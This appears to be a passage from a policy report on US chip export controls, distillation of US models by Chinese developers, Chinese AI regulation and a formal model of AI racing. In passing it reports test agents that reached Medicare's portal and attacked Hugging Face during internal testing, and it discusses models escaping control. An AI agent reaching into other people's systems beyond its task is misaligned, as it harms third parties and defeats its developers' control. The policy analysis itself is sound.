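In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The following month BIS (2026) replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications for chips of this class, including AMD's MI325X. However, BIS kept the presumption for Chinese companies operating in most other countries, so on paper a Chinese company had a better chance of getting a licence for chips in Shanghai than for the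 same chips in Malaysia.

Suppliers applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals, which ran to May 2026, included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, as reported in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). These four companies are all on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and account for about 31% of the approved chips.

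None of these chips had reached China by May, and in July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s there. The approvals are therefore good evidence of how far the administration was willing to relax the controls, but not of how much computing power China gained.

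### The rule of November 2026

BIS released its interim rule on remote access on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if they know it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies covered by the headquarters test. The test covers companies from China, Macau, Russia, Iran and 19 other countries.

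TPP, or total processing performance, is a measure of a chip's maximum speed:

TPP = 2 × M × b

M is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps the chip can perform each second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. This counts as two operations, so the formula multiplies by 2. The factor b is the number of bits (binary digits) in each number. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion steps per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832.

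BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips to get the aggregate figure. Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives just under 758 chips, which news reports round to about 750. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, which gives just over 333 chips. The table uses National Law Review's figures for each chip.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
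| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

By a rough calculation, a developer just below this limit could train a model like Moonshot's Kimi K2, from mid-2025, but not one on the scale of the largest US models. Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. 757 H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed for 16-bit numbers would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and could finish that training in about four months. They would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law.

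BIS adds together data centres that share their work, so a developer cannot avoid the limit by spreading one training run over several buildings. Unlinked sites seem to count separately. A Chinese company might rent smaller amounts of computing at several such sites to answer customers' requests, which does not require all the chips to work together.

Sellers must find out who uses the data centres they supply. If a data centre does not provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule covers a customer from another country that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company. BIS exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, if the exporter reports it.

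Exporters need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS considers these countries more likely than others to be routes to prohibited buyers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes an exception for recipients headquartered in the US, if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

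Existing operators above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Because BIS will decide case by case, the rule could be a near-total ban or a fairly mild restriction.

The rule applies only to exported chips, so it does not cover data centres inside the United States. A Chinese developer could still try to rent computing there, but US authorities could inspect the operator more easily than one in Malaysia.

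The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a note by a US law firm, notes that BIS used to advise companies that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill meant to extend the rules to that service, which passed the House in January but has not become law. BIS now says that a 2023 rule already covered cases in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it has asked companies that broke that rule to report themselves. A company facing a penalty for such a contract could cite the earlier advice in court.

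### What the defence bill would add

Congress may soon settle part of this legal question. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to include three chip bills in the annual defence bill. Her sources were unnamed, and there was not yet a final text or a final vote. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the chip measures now have a good chance of becoming law, though Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed last year.

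For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. An earlier version described by Lau and colleagues would have made the ban permanent. The act would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad, which would give the November rule a firmer basis.

The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location of exported AI chips or to monitor inventories of them. An industry group that includes Nvidia called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia has since announced that it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can locate its chips.

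The Match Act covers the machines that make chips. It tells US officials to negotiate with allies and then impose controls on companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Lawmakers have softened one part so that these companies could still service restricted machines in China with US permission. In July, China objected to all three bills, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

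### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation lets a developer gain some of another model's abilities without access to its weights. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This saves much of the work of writing good examples by hand or finding them through trial and error. US developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about competitors who use false accounts or break a service's terms to do it.

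In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In a September report, it accused seven Chinese developers and gave much larger numbers. The table combines figures from The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

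| Developer accused | Exchanges alleged | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | more than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | more than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | more than 3.4 million | June to July |

Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders cannot check how it linked the accounts to each of them. But OpenAI also says it stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that a September 8 alert from the FBI, NSA and CISA describes systematic copying since 2024 from the models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own records, so their alert is not fully independent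 confirmation.

Moonshot credits Kimi K3's gains to changes in the model's architecture, not to distillation. This does not directly address the claim that Moonshot collected Claude's answers, since it could have used them and gained little. The number of exchanges is evidence of an attempt to copy but does not measure how much the copying helped.

The copying probably helped with only part of the work. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the 23 million exchanges attributed to Moonshot would total about 46 billion tokens, equal to 0.3% of the training data for Kimi K2. A developer therefore still needs much more text and computing power for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Copied answers are more useful in post-training, when the developer improves the model's performance on particular tasks, because a small number of very good examples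 can make a large difference at that stage.

Anthropic argues that distillation is also a safety problem because copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A model trained on Claude's answers does not come with the filters around Claude, but a Chinese developer that built an equally capable model on its own would have no reason to reproduce those filters either. The main danger of distillation is therefore that a capable model without strong safeguards may arrive sooner.

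Export controls are poorly suited to stopping developers abroad from collecting chatbot answers, which look like any other text on the internet. US developers therefore have to do this themselves by checking accounts. These checks burden honest users, especially in countries where many of the false accounts appeared. Infobae reports that Anthropic found that most of the accounts it attributed to Moonshot traced back to Singapore and Japan.

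### Theft of the model itself

A thief who copies a model's weights gets much more than a distiller does. The stolen model has every ability of the original, including those that the developer's filters hide from customers, and the thief does not have to train anything. Running the model still takes chips, but far fewer than training it did. The public accusations against Chinese developers described above concern distillation, not stolen weights. This offers only limited reassurance, because a victim may not notice a theft and a thief has good reason to keep the weights secret.

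The AI Diffusion Rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for some destinations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). The November rule removed this control, which makes it easier for US developers to place their best models in data centres abroad, where the weights may be harder to protect. The change has less effect on espionage, because spies would not have applied for a licence.

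Security at US developers therefore matters more than export paperwork. It lowers both foreign and domestic risk by keeping finished frontier models from foreign rivals and from criminals who might use them against Americans.

Some of the same precautions could also prevent accidents. Strict limits on what can leave a developer's internal network make it harder for a thief to copy large files, and they might also have stopped the test agents that reached Medicare's portal and Hugging Face. Identity checks that expose a distillation campaign can also expose a hacking group. Congress could require all of these measures.

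Guarding model weights does not restrain the developer itself. A company can guard its weights perfectly and still release a dangerous model or test one carelessly. Strong secrecy may also make it harder for outside researchers to find problems, so security rules need to allow access for approved inspectors.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

The clearest signs of delay are recent. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was expected in November but was late, and a source told Reuters that the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said that the company's major releases, now about six months apart, could take more than a year each if it lost all its computing power abroad. Both claims, reported by VOA, come from unnamed people, and those at Moonshot might benefit from describing the rule as harmful if they hope to get it relaxed.

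The rule also cannot explain all of Z.ai's delay, because it had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported the problem. US developers' efforts to stop distillation may have contributed. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects those efforts to affect updates of existing models first, and the loss of rented computing to have a greater effect on the next generation. Ordinary engineering problems could also be responsible.

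Earlier controls did not stop Chinese progress. Z.ai had been on the Entity List for 17 months when it released GLM-5.2, which was only about half a year behind the US frontier. The controls may still have had some effect, since Z.ai might have done better with unrestricted access to chips. The large gap in computing power between the US and China is consistent with this, although American companies also have more money to spend.

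The Institute for Progress estimates that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power is worth about 13 months, or a little over three months for each of the four doublings. By this rough measure, the November rule would add about three months to the US lead if it halved the computing power available to Chinese developers. The effect would vary by developer. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more heavily on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers do.

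Smuggling reduces the effect of chip controls by an unknown amount. The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer. According to a New York Times report summarised by Lau and colleagues, Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months on suspicion of smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List only on November 23, 2026. By then, US intelligence officials had reportedly concluded that a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. China rejects that report.

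Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and three others had wanted for months to list Megaspeed but that the decision belonged to Commerce, VOA reported. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. Whether or not the smuggling allegation is true, the case suggests that disagreement within the government can delay enforcement for months. The new rule gives Commerce many more data centres and customers to check.

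Chinese developers can also use domestic chips. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train models on its Ascend processors. Triolo says China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing power for training and calls 2027 "a critical year" for showing whether its systems can support long training runs. Analysts told VOA that domestic chips may partly fill the gap by then. If they do, the US rule will delay developers such as Moonshot mainly while those developers switch to domestic chips.

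Better methods can make up for some missing chips. Kimi K2 uses only about 3% of its parameters for each token, so training it took about one thirty-first of the computing needed for a model of the same size that uses all of them. But US developers can use similar methods on many more chips, so efficiency alone does not remove their advantage.

This evidence suggests that the controls can delay individual Chinese models by months, and perhaps by a year for a developer that depends on rented Nvidia chips. It does not support the claim that the controls can permanently keep a capable model out of China.

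### Do the controls make China more self-sufficient?

The main objection to the controls, raised by Chan, is that they push China to build its own supply chain. Chinese developers cut off from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which gains customers, money and experience. Washington could give up its strongest means of influence for a temporary lead.

The United States offered China hundreds of thousands of H200s, which are good chips, but Chinese companies received almost none. It is unclear whether US conditions, Chinese reluctance or both held up the deliveries, but China kept working on its own chips even after its companies were allowed to buy American ones. China seems likely to build its own supply chain whether or not Washington relaxes the rules, and the US decision may mainly affect how fast it does so. Controls on chipmaking machines, such as those in the Match Act, are also meant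 to slow that work.

That reply is weaker for rented computing. Moonshot was renting Nvidia chips abroad, apparently in large amounts, and had less need for Huawei's chips while it could. The November rule gives Moonshot a strong reason to switch, so the rule may increase demand for Chinese chips more than the ban on direct sales now does.

Controls may also make it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety. China's Foreign Ministry said the November rule broke understandings between the two countries, and it threatened "necessary measures". Trump and President Xi Jinping still met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect, so the rule did not end high-level contact. But China might still have been willing to share more about dangerous models if the United States had not been trying to slow its developers.

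### Does slowing a rival make its models safer?

A delay helps only if defenders use the extra time, and it does not change what a model can do or how its developer releases it. If Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.5 in March instead of the previous November, Toner's adaptation buffer grows by four months, but the weights will be just as easy to misuse.

A shortage of chips should also limit how many agents a developer can run, and therefore how large an accident in its own tests can be. It does not limit attackers who run an open-weight model on other computers.

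Scarce computing power could also make a developer less careful, because safety tests and training both need it, and a company that has fallen behind may be tempted to skip the tests. There is no public evidence that Chinese developers have responded to the controls in this way. But the controls don't reward better testing, since Moonshot, for example, faces the same restrictions however much it tests Kimi K4.

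BIS could change this by adding safety conditions to its licences, which already restrict what some cloud companies do with model weights. For example, it could let a Chinese developer keep renting computing power in Malaysia on condition that independent testers examined each new model before release. The developer might refuse, or break its promise once it had finished training. If it accepted, the US government would gain influence over Chinese releases that it now lacks, but would have to let a rival advance faster.

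## Does China restrain its own AI developers?

President Trump has long argued that regulating AI would slow American companies and help China take the lead, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). That argument is strongest if China does not place similar limits on its own developers, but Chinese companies need official clearance before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, which US companies do not need at home. The Chinese rules mostly concern what models tell people in China. China's binding rules on catastrophic risks, such as a major cyberattack or a model that escapes control, are much less extensive. China regulates those risks about as lightly as Trump's argument assumes, but so does the US federal government.

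### Rules on content and social harm

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices the internet and answers to the Communist Party's leadership. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers must carry out a security assessment and register if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as most public chatbots could. CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

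China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, explained in 2024 what the assessment involves. A company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, plus at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything about politics.

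The list of risks begins with threats to "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state or break up the country, followed by discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of personal rights. It has no separate entry for help with biological weapons or for a model that evades its developer's control. A model could therefore pass the assessment and still be able to write working attacks on software.

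The measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so they would not cover an internal test like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Labelling rules took effect in September 2025. CAC enforces them with the industry ministry, the police and the broadcasting regulator. Providers must put a visible notice on AI-generated material that could mislead people, and embed a second, hidden label in the file's data. Social media platforms have to check for the hidden label and warn users. The labels help against fraud and fake news, but someone who runs a downloaded model can leave them out.

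The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, deals with AI in more general terms. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, developing ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives officials a basis for later rules but sets no test developers must pass. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the worst breaches of general network-security duties to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million, which is close to the maximum per violation in California's law.

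In July 2026, China added rules for AI services that imitate a human personality, such as virtual companions. The CAC's December 2025 draft mainly targeted emotional dependence. It would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a person take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide. A service would have needed a security assessment once it reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

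CAC enforces its rules. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign, it took action against more than 3,500 AI apps and other products. It can order a provider to suspend a service. These powers are a real burden on Chinese developers, and US developers face no comparable political controls. But CAC's powers protect few people outside China. For example, a hospital in Ohio that downloads Kimi K3 gets no benefit from a content test that Moonshot passed in Beijing.

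The skills companies need for censorship could also help prevent serious misuse, since both require filters and refusal training. So far there is little sign of this in the models Chinese developers publish. CAISI tested DeepSeek and Z.ai models and found weak safeguards against cyber misuse, even though both companies operate under the content rules.

### Guidance on catastrophic risk

TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The second version covers the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the possibility that humans lose control of advanced systems. It recommends measures for developers, service providers and users. Companies do not have to follow it, and it contains no penalties.

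Chinese companies have also made their own safety promises. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments organised by an industry alliance with close ties to the government. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and be more open about their safety work. Z.ai had already signed an international pledge in Seoul in May 2024, agreeing to publish the level of risk at which it would stop developing or releasing a model.

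Few of these promises have led to published evidence. METR's 2025 survey listed 12 companies with published frontier safety policies, none of them Chinese. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, assessed seven developers for its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. It found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities. The two Chinese developers it assessed, DeepSeek and Z.ai, did not.

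Both counts date from 2025, and the second covers only two Chinese companies. But Z.ai published no cyber test results for GLM-5.2 in June 2026 either. These counts cover only what outsiders can check, and Chinese developers may do more, such as testing in private or showing their results to officials.

China's best public work on catastrophic AI risk has come from outside its leading companies. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety consultancy, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks that no developer should accept. The laboratory then tested Chinese and US models and found that none had crossed a red line and that, for cyber attacks, none had crossed a yellow line either. These results are now out of date because they predate the April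 2026 jump in cyber ability that UK AISI measured.

China also has a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. It was formed in early 2025 as a network of existing universities and research institutes, and it has no known power to block a model. The US institute, CAISI, also lacks that power, but it publishes detailed evaluations of named Chinese models.

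### What Announcement 48 would control

China's first detailed legal limits on frontier models are in an export proposal. On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a note by the Beijing law firm JT&N, counts 23 AI technologies among them. The ministries would prohibit exports of six and require a licence for the other 17.

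The prohibited group includes technology that uses AI to write malicious code and alter it to avoid detection, if it meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It also includes high-performance agents for use in such systems, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class under Chinese law. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a note by the international law firm Akin, lists AI tools for finding software flaws among the technologies that would need a licence. Both defenders and attackers use these tools, which may explain why the ministries did not propose to ban them completely.

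A licence would also be necessary for the core technology of a large model, including its weights and source code, if the model meets any one of three tests:

- the developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten for certain abilities or other measures.

The computing test is the same as California's, and no Chinese model had reached it by October 20, according to ChinaTalk (2026). The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. The size test matters more for now because four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, exceed it.

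A size test suits Chinese developers' methods because it can catch capable models that take relatively little computing to train, such as Kimi K2. But a developer could avoid the rule by keeping its model just under 2 trillion parameters. The ranking test is harder to avoid and much less clear. The draft doesn't name a ranking body, and ChinaTalk points out that a model might qualify by reaching the top ten on a single measure, such as number of users.

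The draft would also control some models because of their training data. A company that trains a model on "important data", a less sensitive class than core data, would need a licence to send the weights abroad even if the data itself stayed in China. JT&N describes two exceptions. One is for important data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The other applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, the model does not reproduce it, and the company meets further security conditions.

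These controls would apply only to exports. A Chinese company could still train a model with any of the prohibited abilities and use it inside China, subject to other laws. The catalogue would not require the company to test the model, report an accident or keep its agents away from other people's computers.

### What happens to open-weight releases

The proposal would exempt technology that is already public, so it would not affect the copies of Kimi K3 now in circulation. The exemption does not clearly cover weights that a developer is about to publish for the first time. If Moonshot finished a model with 3 trillion parameters, its weights would be private until released, and putting them online would send controlled technology abroad.

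Moonshot would then need a licence, but it would probably be easy to get. According to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the Commerce Ministry plans automatic licensing for open-source releases, which would let companies export as soon as they register. Officials would learn of the release beforehand, but the proposal includes no test of whether criminals could misuse the model.

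The automatic route applies to restricted technologies, not prohibited ones. If officials treated a general model that is very good at hacking as prohibited malicious-code technology, its developer might have to remove those abilities or keep the weights private. If the ban covers only specialised attack tools, Kimi's developer could publish the next model's weights without removing its hacking abilities.

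Tencent's cuts to the cyber functions of Hy4 suggest that companies take the first possibility seriously. Alibaba may have kept the weights of its latest flagship model private for the same reason, or for commercial reasons.

The draft gives companies another reason to keep their models closed. According to the ministry's answers to questions, reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app or a paid online service. The controls would apply if the company installed the model on a customer's servers abroad, though installing it on the company's own foreign cloud could qualify for automatic approval. Moving from open weights to online services would give Chinese developers more control over misuse, but it would also let Beijing cut off foreign customers.

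In the short run, the proposal could have the opposite effect. ChinaTalk says that exempting published technology gives companies an incentive to rush out large models before the rule becomes final. Developers in a hurry may do less safety testing.

### Registration now, licences later

One part of Announcement 48 is already binding. Since October 16, exporters have had to register any export of the listed technologies beforehand, including exports they had begun but not finished. The Commerce Ministry's official text, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026), requires details of the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. The requirement covers sales of technology, licences for its use abroad and transfers of control to a foreign owner, and the ministry can add other cases.

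ChinaTalk connects the rule on foreign owners to Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. Under the new system, Beijing could use export law to stop a similar sale.

Companies must judge for themselves whether they need to register. The announcement does not mention free downloads as a separate case, but the registration form has a space for exports made without a contract, which could include open-weight releases. A Chinese state broadcaster's social media account reported on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. If the report is right, registration took at most six days and did not stop either company. The account did not name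 the models or mention any safety tests.

The additions to the catalogue still appeared to be a draft in early December. The public comment period ended on November 15, and five days later Akin wrote that both the list of technologies and the activities that companies must register were unsettled. Another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, published a note on the solar-panel controls on December 3, *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), that still called the changes proposed, though the firm seems to have written it during the comment period.

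### China and the United States, duty by duty

The table shows the position in early December 2026. "Law" includes binding regulations as well as statutes.

| Duty | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Get clearance before a public launch | Law: security assessment and registration, mainly about content | Voluntary: federal testing of closed models |
| Keep political content within official limits | Law | No such duty |
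| Label AI-generated material | Law | Law in some states |
| Protect users of human-like companions | Law since July 2026 | Law in some states |
| Publish a plan for catastrophic risks | Voluntary: METR's 2025 survey listed no Chinese company | Law in California, and in New York from January 2027 |
| Test for dangerous capabilities before release | Voluntary; unknown how much companies test in private | Voluntary at federal level; California requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks |
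| Report serious incidents | Law for cybersecurity incidents, usually within hours; unknown whether it covers a model that escapes control | Law in California for critical AI safety incidents |
| Control risks from a company's internal use of models | No specific duty in the generative AI measures; unknown what officials ask for in private | Law in California: the company's safety plan must cover them |
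| Get permission to export model weights | Law: registration. Draft: licences and bans | No general licence rule; the government can still send orders to single companies |
| Stop a dangerous model | Law: CAC can suspend public services that break its rules; unknown whether it would do so over a catastrophic risk | No dedicated law; officials used an export order in June 2026 |

China regulates public launches, content and labels more strictly than the United States does. On catastrophic risk, the two national governments differ little, and California imposes the strongest published duties in either country. Chinese developers already accept delays and legal costs that their US competitors do not, which weakens the argument that the United States should avoid rules because China has none. But it would also be wrong to tell Congress that China already regulates frontier safety.

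### Two readings of Beijing's aims

Some evidence suggests that China is moving towards frontier safety. TC260's framework now covers loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. The Commerce Ministry says it wants to keep dangerous cyber tools away from terrorists and other non-state groups and to keep AI under human control. China would be banning the export of a specific dangerous ability, which the US has not done in a public rule. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) similarly argues that the uncontrolled spread of advanced technology creates the risk. Because it defends government policy in a state newspaper, it is better evidence of Beijing's public position than of its motives.

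The rest of the list is harder to explain as safety policy. It includes chip designs, methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips, voice recognition, and translation of Chinese minority languages. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models and chips are mainly meant to protect Chinese intellectual property, and those on cyber tools and minority languages mainly to protect state security. In recent years China has used the same catalogue to control exports of rare-earth and battery technology, where other countries depend on Chinese producers. The proposal would also restrict exports of some tools for detecting AI-generated fakes, making a useful defence harder to get abroad.

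Xi Jinping treats these aims as connected. In a 2020 speech, he described protecting intellectual property as a matter of national security. An official who accepts that view could support the malicious-code ban because it prevents attacks, protects a Chinese advantage and keeps the tools away from China's enemies. The motive matters less to other countries than which risks the rules reduce. A ban on exporting attack tools would help foreign victims whatever its purpose, while a limit on translation software would not.

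Industrial aims and safety conflict most directly over open weights. Free releases have won Chinese developers users and trust around the world, and the Commerce Ministry wants to encourage such releases. The proposed automatic licence puts the industrial aim first, because it would treat open-weight releases most leniently even though they are the hardest to control. Beijing could change this without a new law by requiring models to be tested for cyber and biological misuse before it grants the licence. The first real evidence of its priorities may come when the ministry has to decide whether to let a leading Chinese company publish a model that is clearly able to attack critical infrastructure.

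## Would stricter rules at home let foreign developers catch up?

David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, says the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. The race argument behind this remark has three premises: strict rules slow US developers, foreign rivals don't slow down with them, and a smaller American lead is dangerous enough to outweigh whatever safety the rules add. The argument fails if any of these is false, and how plausible each one is depends on the rule.

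### What the rules cost in time

Most of the duties in the California and New York laws concern safety plans, tests and reports, and leave developers free to train and release their models. Astral Codex Ten's November 2025 essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates what such duties cost. It puts the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, at about $5 million and $15 million. On that basis, a company might pay $25 million for similar work, while training a model like GPT-6 might cost $25 billion to $75 billion. The tests would add at most 0.1% to the cost of training. People at AI companies told the author that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1%. Outside audits and tracking the location of chips might add another 1%.

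The Institute for Progress estimates that each doubling of computing power is worth about 3.25 months, so we can roughly convert these percentages into time. If costs rose by 2% and a developer cut its computing to match, it would lose about three days. The 2% is a commentator's estimate, but even a 20% increase would set the developer back less than a month.

Security measures can slow a developer more, as Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks suggests. The company's new defences against distillation may also cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But Anthropic says these defences have so far cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. A law requiring such measures could slow US developers slightly and still increase their lead.

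| Rule | Estimated time lost |
|---|---|
| Safety plans, reports and tests | About a day and a half per model |
| The same, with outside audits and chip tracking | About three days per model |
| Security work before training | At least six weeks in Anthropic's case |
| Federal testing of closed models before release | Up to 30 days, now voluntary |
| A wait before using a new model to build its successor | 60 to 90 days in Anthropic's November outline |
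| Training with half the computing power | About three months |

The first premise is therefore weak for the duties in the first two rows and strong for those in the last two. Testing before release falls in between, because customers have to wait but the developer can keep using the model for its own research.

Rules for people who use AI raise a separate problem, because a country could keep the best models and still fall behind in using them. Colorado's original AI Act would have required schools, hospitals and businesses to assess every year whether the AI they used in decisions was discriminatory. Astral Codex Ten argues that such duties could stop small organisations from using AI at all, and that China hopes to gain its advantage by applying AI in areas such as factories and drones. Dropping the safety duties of a few large developers would not solve this problem, because it comes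 from rules on ordinary users.

### What formal models of a race predict

Competition can also make developers skip precautions they could easily take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

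A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. When a second number, μ, is small, the teams have similar capabilities, and cutting corners can easily decide the race.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival's victory. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has only added a risk of ε. The gain and loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives:

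s = μ / (en)

Safety cannot go above 1, so if the formula gives a higher number, every team chooses complete safety. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ = 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
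| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, more teams and more enmity both make a disaster more likely, with one exception. When each team knows only its own capability and μ is large, adding teams makes a disaster less likely, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

More surprisingly, teams take more risks when they know how capable they are. If everyone knows all the capabilities, the leader's choice depends on Δ, its lead over the second team. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the second team could overtake by lowering its own safety to just below s − Δ. That would be worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking therefore gains it nothing if Δ is at least es, so the leader can choose a safety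 level as high as Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4, and a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety. This supports the third premise, because a larger lead allows more precautions.

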